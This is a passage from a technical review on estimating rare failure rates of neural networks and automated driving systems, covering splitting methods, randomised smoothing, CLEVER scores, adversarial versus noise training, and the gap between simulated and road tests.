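The first row is optimistic, because ten moves are often too few to make a copy independent of its starting point. Counting every step as a sample takes only about 6,000 runs in total, since 100 kept inputs each supply a chain of ten samples. However, neighbouring samples in a chain are closely related, so the error grows.

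Keeping half the samples instead of a tenth lowers the ideal error to 14%, but takes 20 stages and nearly four times as many runs. For a fixed number of runs, keeping any fraction between 0.1 and 0.3 gives about the same precision.

### Tests on neural networks

Webb and colleagues adapted splitting to neural networks. They illustrated the problem with a network that steers one unmanned aircraft away from another, but their collision experiment used the small car network mentioned earlier, which has six inputs. At each stage, they kept a tenth of 10,000 samples and made 1,000 moves per sample. A typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for ten billion direct draws.

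These times are for estimates with different precision. For a failure rate of one in a million, ten billion draws give an error of 1%, while the ideal error for splitting with these settings is about 7%. At equal precision, splitting would need about a quarter as many runs for that failure rate, and about 1/1,500 as many for a rate of one in a billion. The team found that the number of moves made little difference on this problem, so 100 moves would probably have been enough.

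For 328 of the 500 safety properties, no input causes a violation. Without a stopping rule, splitting would never finish on these properties, because the threshold would keep moving towards a violation without reaching one. The running estimate can only fall from one stage to the next, so Webb and colleagues stop once it drops below a preset value, *P*<sub>min</sub>, and report zero. They got zero for all 328 properties.

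A zero from this rule means only that the estimate would have fallen below *P*<sub>min</sub> had the run continued. The true failure rate could still be above *P*<sub>min</sub> if the samples had moved away from the failing inputs, so a tester can't report *P*<sub>min</sub> as an upper confidence bound.

The team then changed every pixel of an image at random within a fixed limit and estimated how often a classifier changed its answer. On handwritten digits, 250 moves per sample gave acceptably accurate estimates, and 1,000 gave highly accurate ones. Small colour photographs, which have about four times as many input values, needed more moves. The largest network had about two million parameters, and memory limited the team to 300 samples per stage. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, while five million direct draws took about an hour. The two methods agreed wherever failures were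 common enough for direct sampling to measure.

In another experiment, they tracked a digit classifier as it was trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was already mostly robust to changes of that size. Training made it more robust to changes of 0.2, but its robustness to changes of 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the data. The formal method they used for comparison ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3.

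### Restarting a drive partway through

A tester can copy a dangerous simulated drive up to some moment and let it continue with fresh random errors. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) does this with rules written in signal temporal logic. A monitor updates and stores each rule's score at every time step. When the score threshold rises, the software finds when a kept run first crossed it and restarts the simulation from that moment.

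In their scenario, a car travelling at 20 metres per second must change lanes to avoid a stationary obstacle 25 metres ahead. A slow vehicle ahead cuts into the overtaking lane after 0.6 seconds, and another merges from the right after one second. The simulation lasts four seconds. The only randomness comes from a perception error model of a LiDAR detector, which the team fitted to 65,500 real detection records. The model produces missed vehicles and position errors.

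They started with 250 runs and replaced the safest 25 at each stage. The importance sampler in the table used the cross-entropy method to learn its proposal distribution.

| Traffic rule | Direct, 100,000 runs | Direct, 250 runs | Importance sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 7.6 × 10⁻²² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
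| Don't hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Splitting gave estimates close to the reference rates for the first three rules, while importance sampling was wrong by many orders of magnitude. For the rarest violation, splitting's estimate was about seven times too high. The reference rate for that rule is based on only about five violations, but the resulting uncertainty is too small to explain the gap.

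The savings are harder to judge. When each stage replaces a tenth of the runs, reaching these rates takes roughly 45 to 95 stages, or about 1,400 to 2,600 runs, many of them partial. That is far fewer than 100,000 but many more than the 250 runs given to direct sampling. With 1,400 runs, direct sampling would estimate the first rate with an error of about 28%, compared with a published spread of 70% for splitting. At least one of the published spreads is larger than five repetitions could produce, so they are difficult to interpret. Splitting probably offers little advantage until violations are rarer than about one in a thousand. Innes and Ramamoorthy also caution that comparing the methods' efficiency is complicated.

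The results were also sensitive to how many runs the team replaced. For the rarest violation, replacing too few or too many often led to an "extinction", in which all the runs have the same score and none is left to copy. A run is scored by its worst moment, so copies all get the same score if that moment falls in the part they share and nothing worse follows.

Restarting partway through works for errors that change from frame to frame, but not for a cause that stays fixed for the whole approach. If each run draws its fog density at the start, its copies keep that density, so 250 starting runs can test only 250 densities. To test others, the tester has to change the density and run the approach again from the beginning.

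### Moving faster with gradients

Random steps are slow because most of them lead nowhere useful. For a neural network, software can cheaply compute the gradient of the score, which gives the direction of input change that raises the score fastest. A hard threshold provides no slope to follow, so gradient methods replace it with a penalty:

$$\pi_\beta(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{-\beta V(x)}$$

Here *V*(*x*) measures how far input *x* is from failing and is zero if it fails. With β = 0, this is the original distribution. As β rises from stage to stage, the samples concentrate on failures.

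Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, compared a gradient-based method with the older method of Webb and colleagues. On a digit classifier, the gradient method needed ten moves per stage to reach the reference value, while the older method needed at least 500 and gave estimates that were far too low with fewer. On ResNet18, a photograph classifier with about 11 million parameters, the older method estimated a failure rate of zero even with many samples and moves, while the gradient method found failures. The advantage depends on how rare the failures are. In a simple test with a known failure rate of one in a million, the two kinds of method performed about equally well once they had enough runs, but at one in a trillion the gradient methods were clearly better.

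A tester may only need to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) adapts splitting to test this, with guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) also uses gradients and a gradual penalty. It adds a neural network, trained at each stage to map the samples onto a standard normal distribution. This mapping makes oddly shaped regions easier to explore. It also makes successive stages overlap more, which reduces the error in the ratio between them.

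They gave each method the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem, and repeated each test ten times. The table gives relative errors, calculated from their published mean squared errors.

| System | Failure rate | Direct sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing car | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
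| Rocket landing, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing driver A | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing driver B | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did well on the rockets, even though each trial had 100 random inputs describing gusts of wind. It did worse than direct sampling on the hill-climbing car, where the failing inputs form a thin, curved region that random steps explore badly. (That car's controller came with a formal proof that it would succeed from any starting position in a given range, provided the car started at rest. The failures appeared when the team added a tiny random starting speed.)

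The racing drivers are neural networks that steer from images. Their average scores were almost identical, at 903 and 899, but driver A failed about 2.6 times as often as the other. The game's rendering engine doesn't provide gradients, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a simpler statistical model to the scores and used its gradients. Testers of a complete driving system would usually have the same problem, but gradients are readily available for a detector tested alone.

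### Choosing between splitting and importance sampling

Importance sampling is harder with many random inputs because the weights can become erratic, as in the braking test, and there are sometimes a very large number of separate failure regions. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* reports a "huge" number of important failure points for a digit classifier with just two layers of 20 neurons. Splitting avoids the weights but still needs more moves when there are more inputs, as with the colour photographs. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing, practitioners who already use subset simulation say the large number of scenario variables is a key limitation.

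Importance sampling can work with only a pass or fail for each run if the tester knows which inputs are dangerous, but splitting needs finely graded scores to rank the runs. For a classifier, Webb and colleagues use the highest output for a wrong label minus the output for the original label. A count of missed frames is less suitable because many runs will have the same count.

Restarting a drive partway through requires a simulator that can save and restore everything, including the tracker's memory and the planner's state. If the simulator can't do this, the tester can treat the whole sequence of random errors as one long input, change it slightly and rerun the drive from the start. Importance sampling needs no restarts, but the tester must be able to calculate the probability of each error, not just draw new errors as in splitting by restarts.

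Methods whose runs don't depend on one another, such as direct sampling and the final draws of importance sampling, benefit most from parallel computing. In splitting, the moves and stages have to happen in order. With 1,000 samples, 100 moves and six stages, splitting on 1,000 machines would take 501 rounds, or about 84 minutes at ten seconds per run. Direct sampling would take about 51 hours on the same machines to reach the same ideal error. With 100,000 machines, direct sampling would take only 31 minutes, while splitting with 1,000 samples would still take 84.

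### When the score leads the wrong way

The estimated failure rate can be too high if some inputs pass the score's final threshold without causing a failure. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a standard version of subset simulation on 100 digit images. Its average estimate was 0.96%, while a million direct draws per image gave 0.40%. They attribute the overestimate to a threshold that was too loose. A tester can avoid this by using the score only to choose which samples to keep, and counting actual failures in the last stage.

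An estimate that is too low is more dangerous and harder to notice. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) gives the example of a system with two random disturbances, which fails if the first exceeds 4 standard deviations or the second exceeds 5. The first disturbance causes 99% of failures, and the total failure rate is 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. But the score at first rises much faster with the second disturbance, so the early stages discard nearly all the samples that would lead to failures from the first. A run that loses all of these samples will estimate a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, a hundred times too low.

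With 500 samples per stage, most of 10,000 repeated runs lost the main failure type. The average over all the runs was still 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, almost exactly the true rate, because the few runs that kept the main type gave estimates well above it. A tester who gets nine low estimates and one high one should therefore average all ten rather than discard the high one as an outlier or report the median, although an average of so few runs is very uncertain.

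Repeating the run reveals the problem only if at least one run finds the main type. The published spread suggests that around 85% of runs missed it. At that rate, five runs would all miss it 44% of the time, and 20 runs 4% of the time. Increasing the samples to 4,000 per stage also helped, cutting the typical error from a factor of about 78 to a factor of 5.

Tracing the failing samples back to the first stage is also useful. Even in an ideal run with 1,000 samples and six stages, they descend from only about 27 of the original draws, because each round of copying eliminates some family lines. If they all descend from two or three original draws, or all fail in the same way, the samples have probably collapsed onto one type of failure.

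Kanjilal and Bect divide the inputs into groups by direction and give each group its own threshold, so that no direction loses all its samples early. With two well-chosen groups and 500 samples per stage, the typical error fell to a factor of about 3, and the method needed 6% more runs. When one group contained the main failure type and half of the minor one, the error was as large as it was without groups.

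## What random testing says about a deliberate attack

A system that fails only once in a million trials with random perturbations may still be easy for an attacker to fool. The attacker can choose the direction that does the most damage, and random noise almost never points that way. In one simple case, a tester can calculate how much smaller the attacker's change is than the random noise needed to cause a failure.

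### From errors in noise to the nearest error

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, is a list of 150,528 brightness values. The length of a change to the image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to those values. If a tester adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value, the length of the noise is nearly always close to σ√150,528, or 388σ.

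Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the image, like a wall. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. Such a variable exceeds 2.33σ about 1% of the time. So if 1% of the noisy images are misclassified, the wall is 2.33σ away. For an error rate μ, the distance is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

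where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An attacker who pushes straight at the wall needs a change about 170 times shorter than the noise. With σ = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the noise typically changes each value by about 25 of the 255 brightness levels. The attacker's change is as long as one that alters 3,500 of the 150,528 values by a single level.

Making errors rarer moves the wall surprisingly little:

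| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | How many times longer the noise is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 167 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 65 |

Cutting the error rate ten-million-fold, from the first row to the last, makes the attacker's change only 2.6 times longer.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tested how far off the formula is for several classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. For each test image, the researchers found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with an attack that moves the image step by step towards a wrong answer. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. A classifier trained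 against attacks deviated the most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

For a single image, the nearest error can be much closer than the error rate in noise predicts. With noise of σ = 0.08, one ImageNet classifier mistook a photograph of a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time, which predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could use any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The prediction can also be wrong in the other direction. A handwritten-digit classifier trained against attacks became more robust to small deliberate changes without getting any better in noise.

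For noisy images, part of the result needs no assumption about the network. If a share μ of the noisy versions of an image are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy versions lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from a theorem about the normal distribution, which also shows that the median distance to an error is largest when the boundary is flat. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar bound for clean inputs, but only for a simple artificial dataset.

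The theorem limits how robust a network can be at a given error rate. A low error rate doesn't guarantee any robustness, because errors can lie right next to the image in a region too thin for random noise to hit. A tester who sees no errors in a billion noisy copies therefore can't rule out an error 0.1σ from the image.

### Turning random samples into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing gets around the sliver by changing the classifier. The system classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the label with the most votes. An image inside a thin sliver of errors would fool the original classifier, but too few of its noisy copies land in the sliver to change the vote.

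Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. If the original classifier gives the winning label to a share *p* of the noisy copies, with *p* above one half, no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. This is the flat-boundary formula again, since *p* is 1 − μ, but here it is a guarantee. An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The shift does the most damage if all the wrong answers lie behind a flat wall that faces it, and even then the winning label keeps a majority until the shift reaches *R*.

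Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on *p* from the count.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula and report the radius. Otherwise, report no result.

Step 2 uses new copies because the first 100 votes helped choose the label, just as a test set is held back from training.

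The number of votes limits the radius, even for a classifier that never makes a mistake. If all *n* votes agree, the lower bound on *p* at 99.9% confidence is 0.001<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is the zero-failure bound from ordinary testing.

| Unanimous votes | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1 million | 4.35σ |
| 10 million | 4.83σ |

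More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Correct, with no guarantee required | Correct, with the radius guaranteed | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

A change of length 1.0 could alter 100 of the values by about 25 brightness levels each, or 1,000 of them by 8.

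The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the original network, so the car would have to run the vote on the road. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds, which is three frames at 20 frames a second. With so few votes, the procedure gave no answer on 12% of images because the result was too close. If it gives no answer for a stop sign, the car has missed the sign. An attacker can also cause this with a change slightly shorter than the radius.

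Later work has reduced the computation needed for the guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on the classifier's output probabilities. This cuts the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. It also removes the need to train the network on noisy images first.

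### Stickers, fog and object detectors

A sticker that covers 1% of the image and changes each value there by half the brightness range has a length of about 19 by this measure, more than six times the largest radius in the ImageNet results. Thin fog that shifts every value by only 5% of the range has the same length. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the guarantee, which covers all changes shorter than *R*, cannot be extended to longer ones if the tester knows only how the votes split under normal noise.

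Covering fog or a rotated camera therefore requires a different kind of random change. For example, the system could take a vote over its outputs at random rotation angles, and the guarantee would then cover a range of angles. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites work that extended smoothing to geometric transformations, and *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) continues in this direction with changes that meaningfully alter an image's content. A guarantee for fog would apply only to fog as the software models it.

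For stickers, researchers mostly limit the area of the change instead of its length. *CertMask* (2025) describes a set of masks, at least one of which completely covers the patch wherever it is, provided the patch size is known in advance. The copy of the image with that mask contains none of the patch, so the attacker can't influence its label. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends patch guarantees to classifiers that give an image several labels. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) guarantees an alarm for every harmful patched version of certain images, including some that the classifier mislabels even without a patch. *MRCert* (2026) addresses images that already contain a patch when the system receives them.

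A car needs an object detector, and progress on detectors has been slower. According to *LipSSD* (2026), formal verification does not yet work for large detectors. Median smoothing, a relative of the voting method, gives guarantees for both the position of a box and its label, but again only for changes up to a certain length. It is also hard to use in a car, where the detector has to answer quickly.

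*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares two defences with guarantees and nine without, using one to three patches per scene. The guarantees apply only to a stated number and size of patches. One of the two, ObjectSeeker, lost relatively little accuracy as patches were added, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with their number. Two of the defences without guarantees detected objects more accurately than either defence with one, but the comparison can't rule out that they would fail against a patch designed to defeat them.

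As of late 2026, a tester can get a guarantee for a small sign classifier against a patch of known size, but there is no practical guarantee for a full driving detector against an arbitrary sticker. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues the more general point in its title.

### Extrapolating to the worst case

Another approach tries to use random samples to estimate the distance to the nearest error, without changing the classifier. The best-known version is the CLEVER score, from Weng, Zhang and colleagues' *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018).

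The margin *g* is the classifier's score for its chosen label minus its score for another label. The classifier can switch to the other label only if the margin falls to zero. If the margin never changes faster than *L* per unit of distance, the attacker has to change the image by a distance of at least *g*/*L*. For example, if *g* is 2 and *L* is 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can cause the switch.

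The maximum slope is hard to find. Weng and colleagues measured the slope at 1,024 random points near the image, kept the steepest, and repeated this 500 times. They then fitted a curve to the 500 maxima using extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. The curve's upper end point is their estimate of *L*. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records.

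A true lower limit on the change needed to fool a network can't exceed the length of a change that does fool it. For the classifier Inception-v3, the score exceeded the length of such a change for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on which wrong label the attack aimed at. For two other networks, it did so for at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the overshoot was usually small, but a tester who needs a safe limit can't rely on a score that is too high for up to a quarter of images.

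Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the overestimate can be unlimited. Suppose the system rounds each brightness value to one of 255 levels before classifying the image. Its output is then flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Random points nearly always land on the flat parts, where the slope is zero, so the CLEVER score takes its maximum value even though rounding has barely changed how easy the network is to fool. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps satisfies the method's mathematical assumptions, but the method still fails in the same way, with no warning to the tester. Goodfellow notes that CLEVER only estimates a bound, and the estimate may not be a valid bound.

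Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is meant for developers who know how their system processes an image, so they can leave the rounding step out when calculating slopes. When the team did this for an ImageNet network with coarse rounding, the average score for attacks aimed at a random label fell from 0.36 to 0.26 instead of rising sharply. This deals with rounding that the tester knows about, but it doesn't help if the slope is steep only in a small region that none of the 512,000 points hit.

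*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes the score among its standard measures, so it is still easy to obtain. It is reasonable for comparing two similar networks, but it should not be reported as a guarantee. The same caution applies to estimating a crash probability by fitting a curve to the closest approaches in simulated drives. If glare causes the crashes and none of the sampled drives had glare, the curve describes a different kind of event from those crashes.

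### Training against attacks and training against noise

If errors under random noise and nearby errors are related, training against one might reduce the other. Zhang and colleagues test this in their benchmark, PRBench, on 229 models, seven image datasets and ten network designs. Some models were trained on randomly perturbed images and others on images altered by an attack during training (adversarial training). A hybrid method, AT-PR, looks for attacks surrounded by a large region of other errors.

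The table gives results for one network on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. Small noise changes each value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and large noise by up to 0.12.

| Training | Clean images correct | Correct under AutoAttack | Stay correct, small noise | Stay correct, large noise | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 3 |
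| Random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 3 |
| Attacks (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 30 |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 160 |

Models trained on noise gained no protection against strong attacks, but those trained on attacks also performed better under noise. Based on results like these, Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness.

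That conclusion depends on how they count. The two noise columns include only images that the model classified correctly before any noise, and the attack-trained model got many more images wrong to begin with. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all images that are correct in noise:

| Training | Small noise, all images | Large noise, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 44.6% |
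| Random noise | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Attacks (PGD) | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.1% | 82.4% |

The second table is closer to a failure rate, which counts every missed sign. In that table, the attack-trained model is the worst of the four under small noise. Attack training helps only when the noise is fairly strong.

Training on attacks has other drawbacks too. PGD training took ten times as long as training on noise, and the model was 25 percentage points more accurate under attack on its training images than on new ones. Attack training can also make a model worse at handling some natural perturbations. Ford and colleagues found that it cut accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%. Training on noise can have a similar effect. It raised an ImageNet classifier's accuracy in noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered it in fog from 60% to 54%, which would probably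 be a bad trade for a car that meets more fog than sensor noise.

Training can make a network more robust to random noise but less robust to attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) generates attacks during training but gives less weight to the most extreme ones. Compared with PGD training of the same CIFAR-10 network, this raised the share of images that stay correctly classified under the strongest noise tested from 77.0% to 80.6%, but lowered accuracy under a PGD attack from 45.8% to 32.5%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories, a larger network gained about 8 points under noise and lost about 7 under attack. A team that tracked only the random failure rate would count both results as improvements.

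### Reporting both results

A tester should report a random failure rate and an attack result side by side. The tester might write, "Under the stated fog and noise, the detector missed 2 stop signs in a million independent encounters, so the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 6.3 in a million. An attacker who had the detector's weights and could cover at most 20% of the sign with stickers made it miss the sign in 130 of 400 encounters."

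Neither the error rate in random noise nor the accuracy under attack can substitute for the other. In the PRBench results, the ordinary and noise-trained models both scored 0% under attack, but their error rates in large noise were 53% and 30%, respectively. The noise-trained and PGD-trained models performed almost equally in small noise, but the noise-trained model resisted no attacks while the PGD-trained model resisted nearly half.

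Measuring only random noise is fine if the report makes that clear. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, define a network's robustness as the error level it stays below in, say, 95% of random noise draws. This is quick to compute for any network, but it doesn't measure robustness to a deliberate attack.

A tester who wants to infer one result from the other has to state the assumption that connects them and check that it holds. For the flat-boundary formula, the tester has to run attacks on a sample of images and compare the distances found with those the formula predicts. For randomised smoothing, the car must use the vote, and the claim must cover only changes shorter than the radius.

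Noise tests can also help check a defence against attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had made attacks harder to compute without removing the nearby errors, and none of them improved performance in noise. If a new defence seems to stop every attack but leaves the error rate in noise unchanged, the tester should suspect that the attacks were too weak and try stronger ones. Occasionally such a defence does work, as it did for the handwritten-digit classifier.

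## Whether simulated failure rates hold on the road

A simulated failure rate can be too low or too high. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls it false confidence when a simulator does not reproduce failures that happen on the road, and a false alarm when it produces failures that never happen there. False confidence can put an unsafe car on the road, while false alarms waste engineers' time.

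One review covered 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 107 reported measures of sensor data or perception, and only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Researchers therefore know more about whether simulated sensor data resemble real data than about whether a simulated test has the same result as a road test.

### Where the gap comes from

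| Difference between test and road | Example | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic sensor data | Simulated fog deletes scattered LiDAR points, while real fog hides a whole car | The failure rate in fog is wrong |
| Wrong frequencies | Dense fog makes up 0.1% of the test and 0.3% of real encounters | Failures in fog get too little weight |
| Missing conditions | The test has no striped fences | Failures near such fences don't count at all |
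| Parts of the vehicle left out | The real car remembers signs and the simulated one doesn't | The rate may be too high or too low |
| Software changed since the test | Engineers have retrained the detector | The rate describes a different system |

Striped fences can cause errors in cars that judge distance by comparing images from two cameras. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusion of Depth* that simple repeating patterns can disrupt this comparison. With one commercial stereo camera, their deliberately designed patterns made an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. Regularly spaced objects can cause the same kind of error with no attacker present, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Tests that vary only noise, blur and weather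 would miss these errors.

### What carries over when conditions change

If only the frequencies are wrong, a tester can still bound the failure rate on the road. Divide all encounters into conditions, and let condition *i* make up a share *t*ᵢ of the test and *r*ᵢ of real encounters, with failure rate *f*ᵢ in both. If no condition is more than *C* times as common on the road as in the test, then

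$$p_{\text{road}} = \sum_i r_i f_i \;\le\; \sum_i C\,t_i f_i = C\,p_{\text{test}}$$

An upper confidence bound scales the same way. If the test gives a bound of 3 in a million and *C* is 5, the bound for the road is 15 in a million.

The bound is often loose. In the earlier example with five severity levels, tripling the share of the worst level from 0.1% to 0.3% makes *C* equal to 3. The bound then rises from 0.113% to 0.339%, but the true rate is only 0.213%, because the other levels did not become more common.

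*C* also has to cover combinations of conditions. In the earlier example, a test that draws rain and drops on the lens independently produces them together only about a tenth as often as they occur together on the road, so *C* is about 10 even though each condition has the right frequency.

A tester can keep *C* small by including dangerous conditions more often than they are likely to occur on the road. If dense fog makes up 1% of the test and at most 0.5% of real encounters, it is at most half as common on the road as in the test. Everything else is at most 100/99 times as common, so *C* is about 1.01. The extra dangerous conditions raise the measured failure rate, which makes the bound more cautious.

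Knowing only that the test and the road are similar overall gives a much weaker guarantee. A standard measure of mismatch is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The road failure rate can exceed the tested rate by at most this distance. If the distance is 1% and the tested rate is one in a million, the road rate could be just over 1%, about ten thousand times the tested rate, because the car could fail in all the encounters that make up the mismatch.

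The distance would have to be around one in a million to be useful here. Confirming from road records that untested conditions make up less than a millionth of driving takes about three million independent records with no such condition in them. Bounding the failure rate directly would take the same number of failure-free encounters.

For a condition that the test leaves out, *C* is infinite, so the tester has to add the failures from that condition separately. If the condition covers 0.1% of driving and the car fails in 1% of those cases, it adds 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate, which is ten times a tested rate of one in a million. If nobody knows how often the car fails in that condition, it could add as much as 0.1%.

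The remaining differences change the failure rates *f*ᵢ themselves. Let *B* be the largest factor by which the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one in any tested condition. If untested conditions make up a share *u* of driving and have failure rate *p*<sub>u</sub>, then

$$p_{\text{road}} \le B\,C\,p_{\text{test}} + u\,p_u$$

With *B* = 2, *C* = 5, a tested bound of 3 in a million and the untested condition above, the bound on the road failure rate is 40 in a million. Weather records can help estimate *C* and *u*, but estimating *B* requires comparing simulated and real driving. *B* has no finite value if the car sometimes fails on the road in a condition where it never fails in the simulator.

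### Simulated images and real perception errors

The engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said a simulator can be good enough for planning but unsuitable for perception. A planner may need only accurate positions and speeds, while a detector also responds to shadows, reflections and the sensor's own behaviour.

*DriveE2E* (2025) describes a detector that found vehicles less accurately in simulated images than in a real dataset, mostly because the sensor data differed. Accuracy drops similarly between real datasets recorded by different cars, so replacing the simulator with another car's recordings may not solve the problem.

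Even if a model gives the same output for a real photograph and its simulated copy, it may rely on different parts of the two images. For example, a steering model might use the lane edges in the photograph but a patch of sky in the copy. Fog that hid the lane edges would then barely affect the model in simulation but could make it fail on the road.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, looked for such differences using real drives and a virtual dataset that recreates those drives frame by frame. They tested images from ten generators on three perception models. For each image, they searched for a small pixel change that would shift the model's output by a set amount. They treated the pixels that changed most as the evidence the model relied on, then compared the evidence in the real and generated images.

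Realistic images and matching outputs did not reliably indicate that the model was using the same evidence. The generators' rankings on these measures agreed weakly and inconsistently at best. The search for evidence is noisy, and the result covers only one set of scenes, but it is a good reason not to validate a simulator on clean images alone. Testers should also check that real and simulated perturbations cause the same errors.

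Generated video makes it more urgent to check simulated failure rates against the road. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a model that generates driving video for seven cameras, in clips that can run 45 seconds or longer, and responds to the actions of Xiaomi's driving software. The paper reports two common quality scores, FID and FVD, which compare the overall statistics of generated and real footage. *DriveCtrl* (2026) points out that these scores don't measure whether a scene is plausible. They also don't measure whether a detector misses the same signs in generated video as on the road. *Drive&Gen* (2025), which covers tests of driving models on generated video, notes continuing concerns about the realism of simulated sensor data.

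Mixing real and simulated parts can make tests more realistic. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that camera images from pure simulation matched real ones poorly, while images from mixed reality, which adds virtual objects to a real vehicle's view, came closer. But the obstacle check covered distances of only 40 to 120 centimetres, so it doesn't show how well either method works at braking distance.

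Direct comparisons between simulation and full-size cars are usually small. Vassilev and colleagues found that the drop in performance on their real drives was in line with their simulations, but their real tests were far less extensive than the simulated ones.

### The Munich road tests

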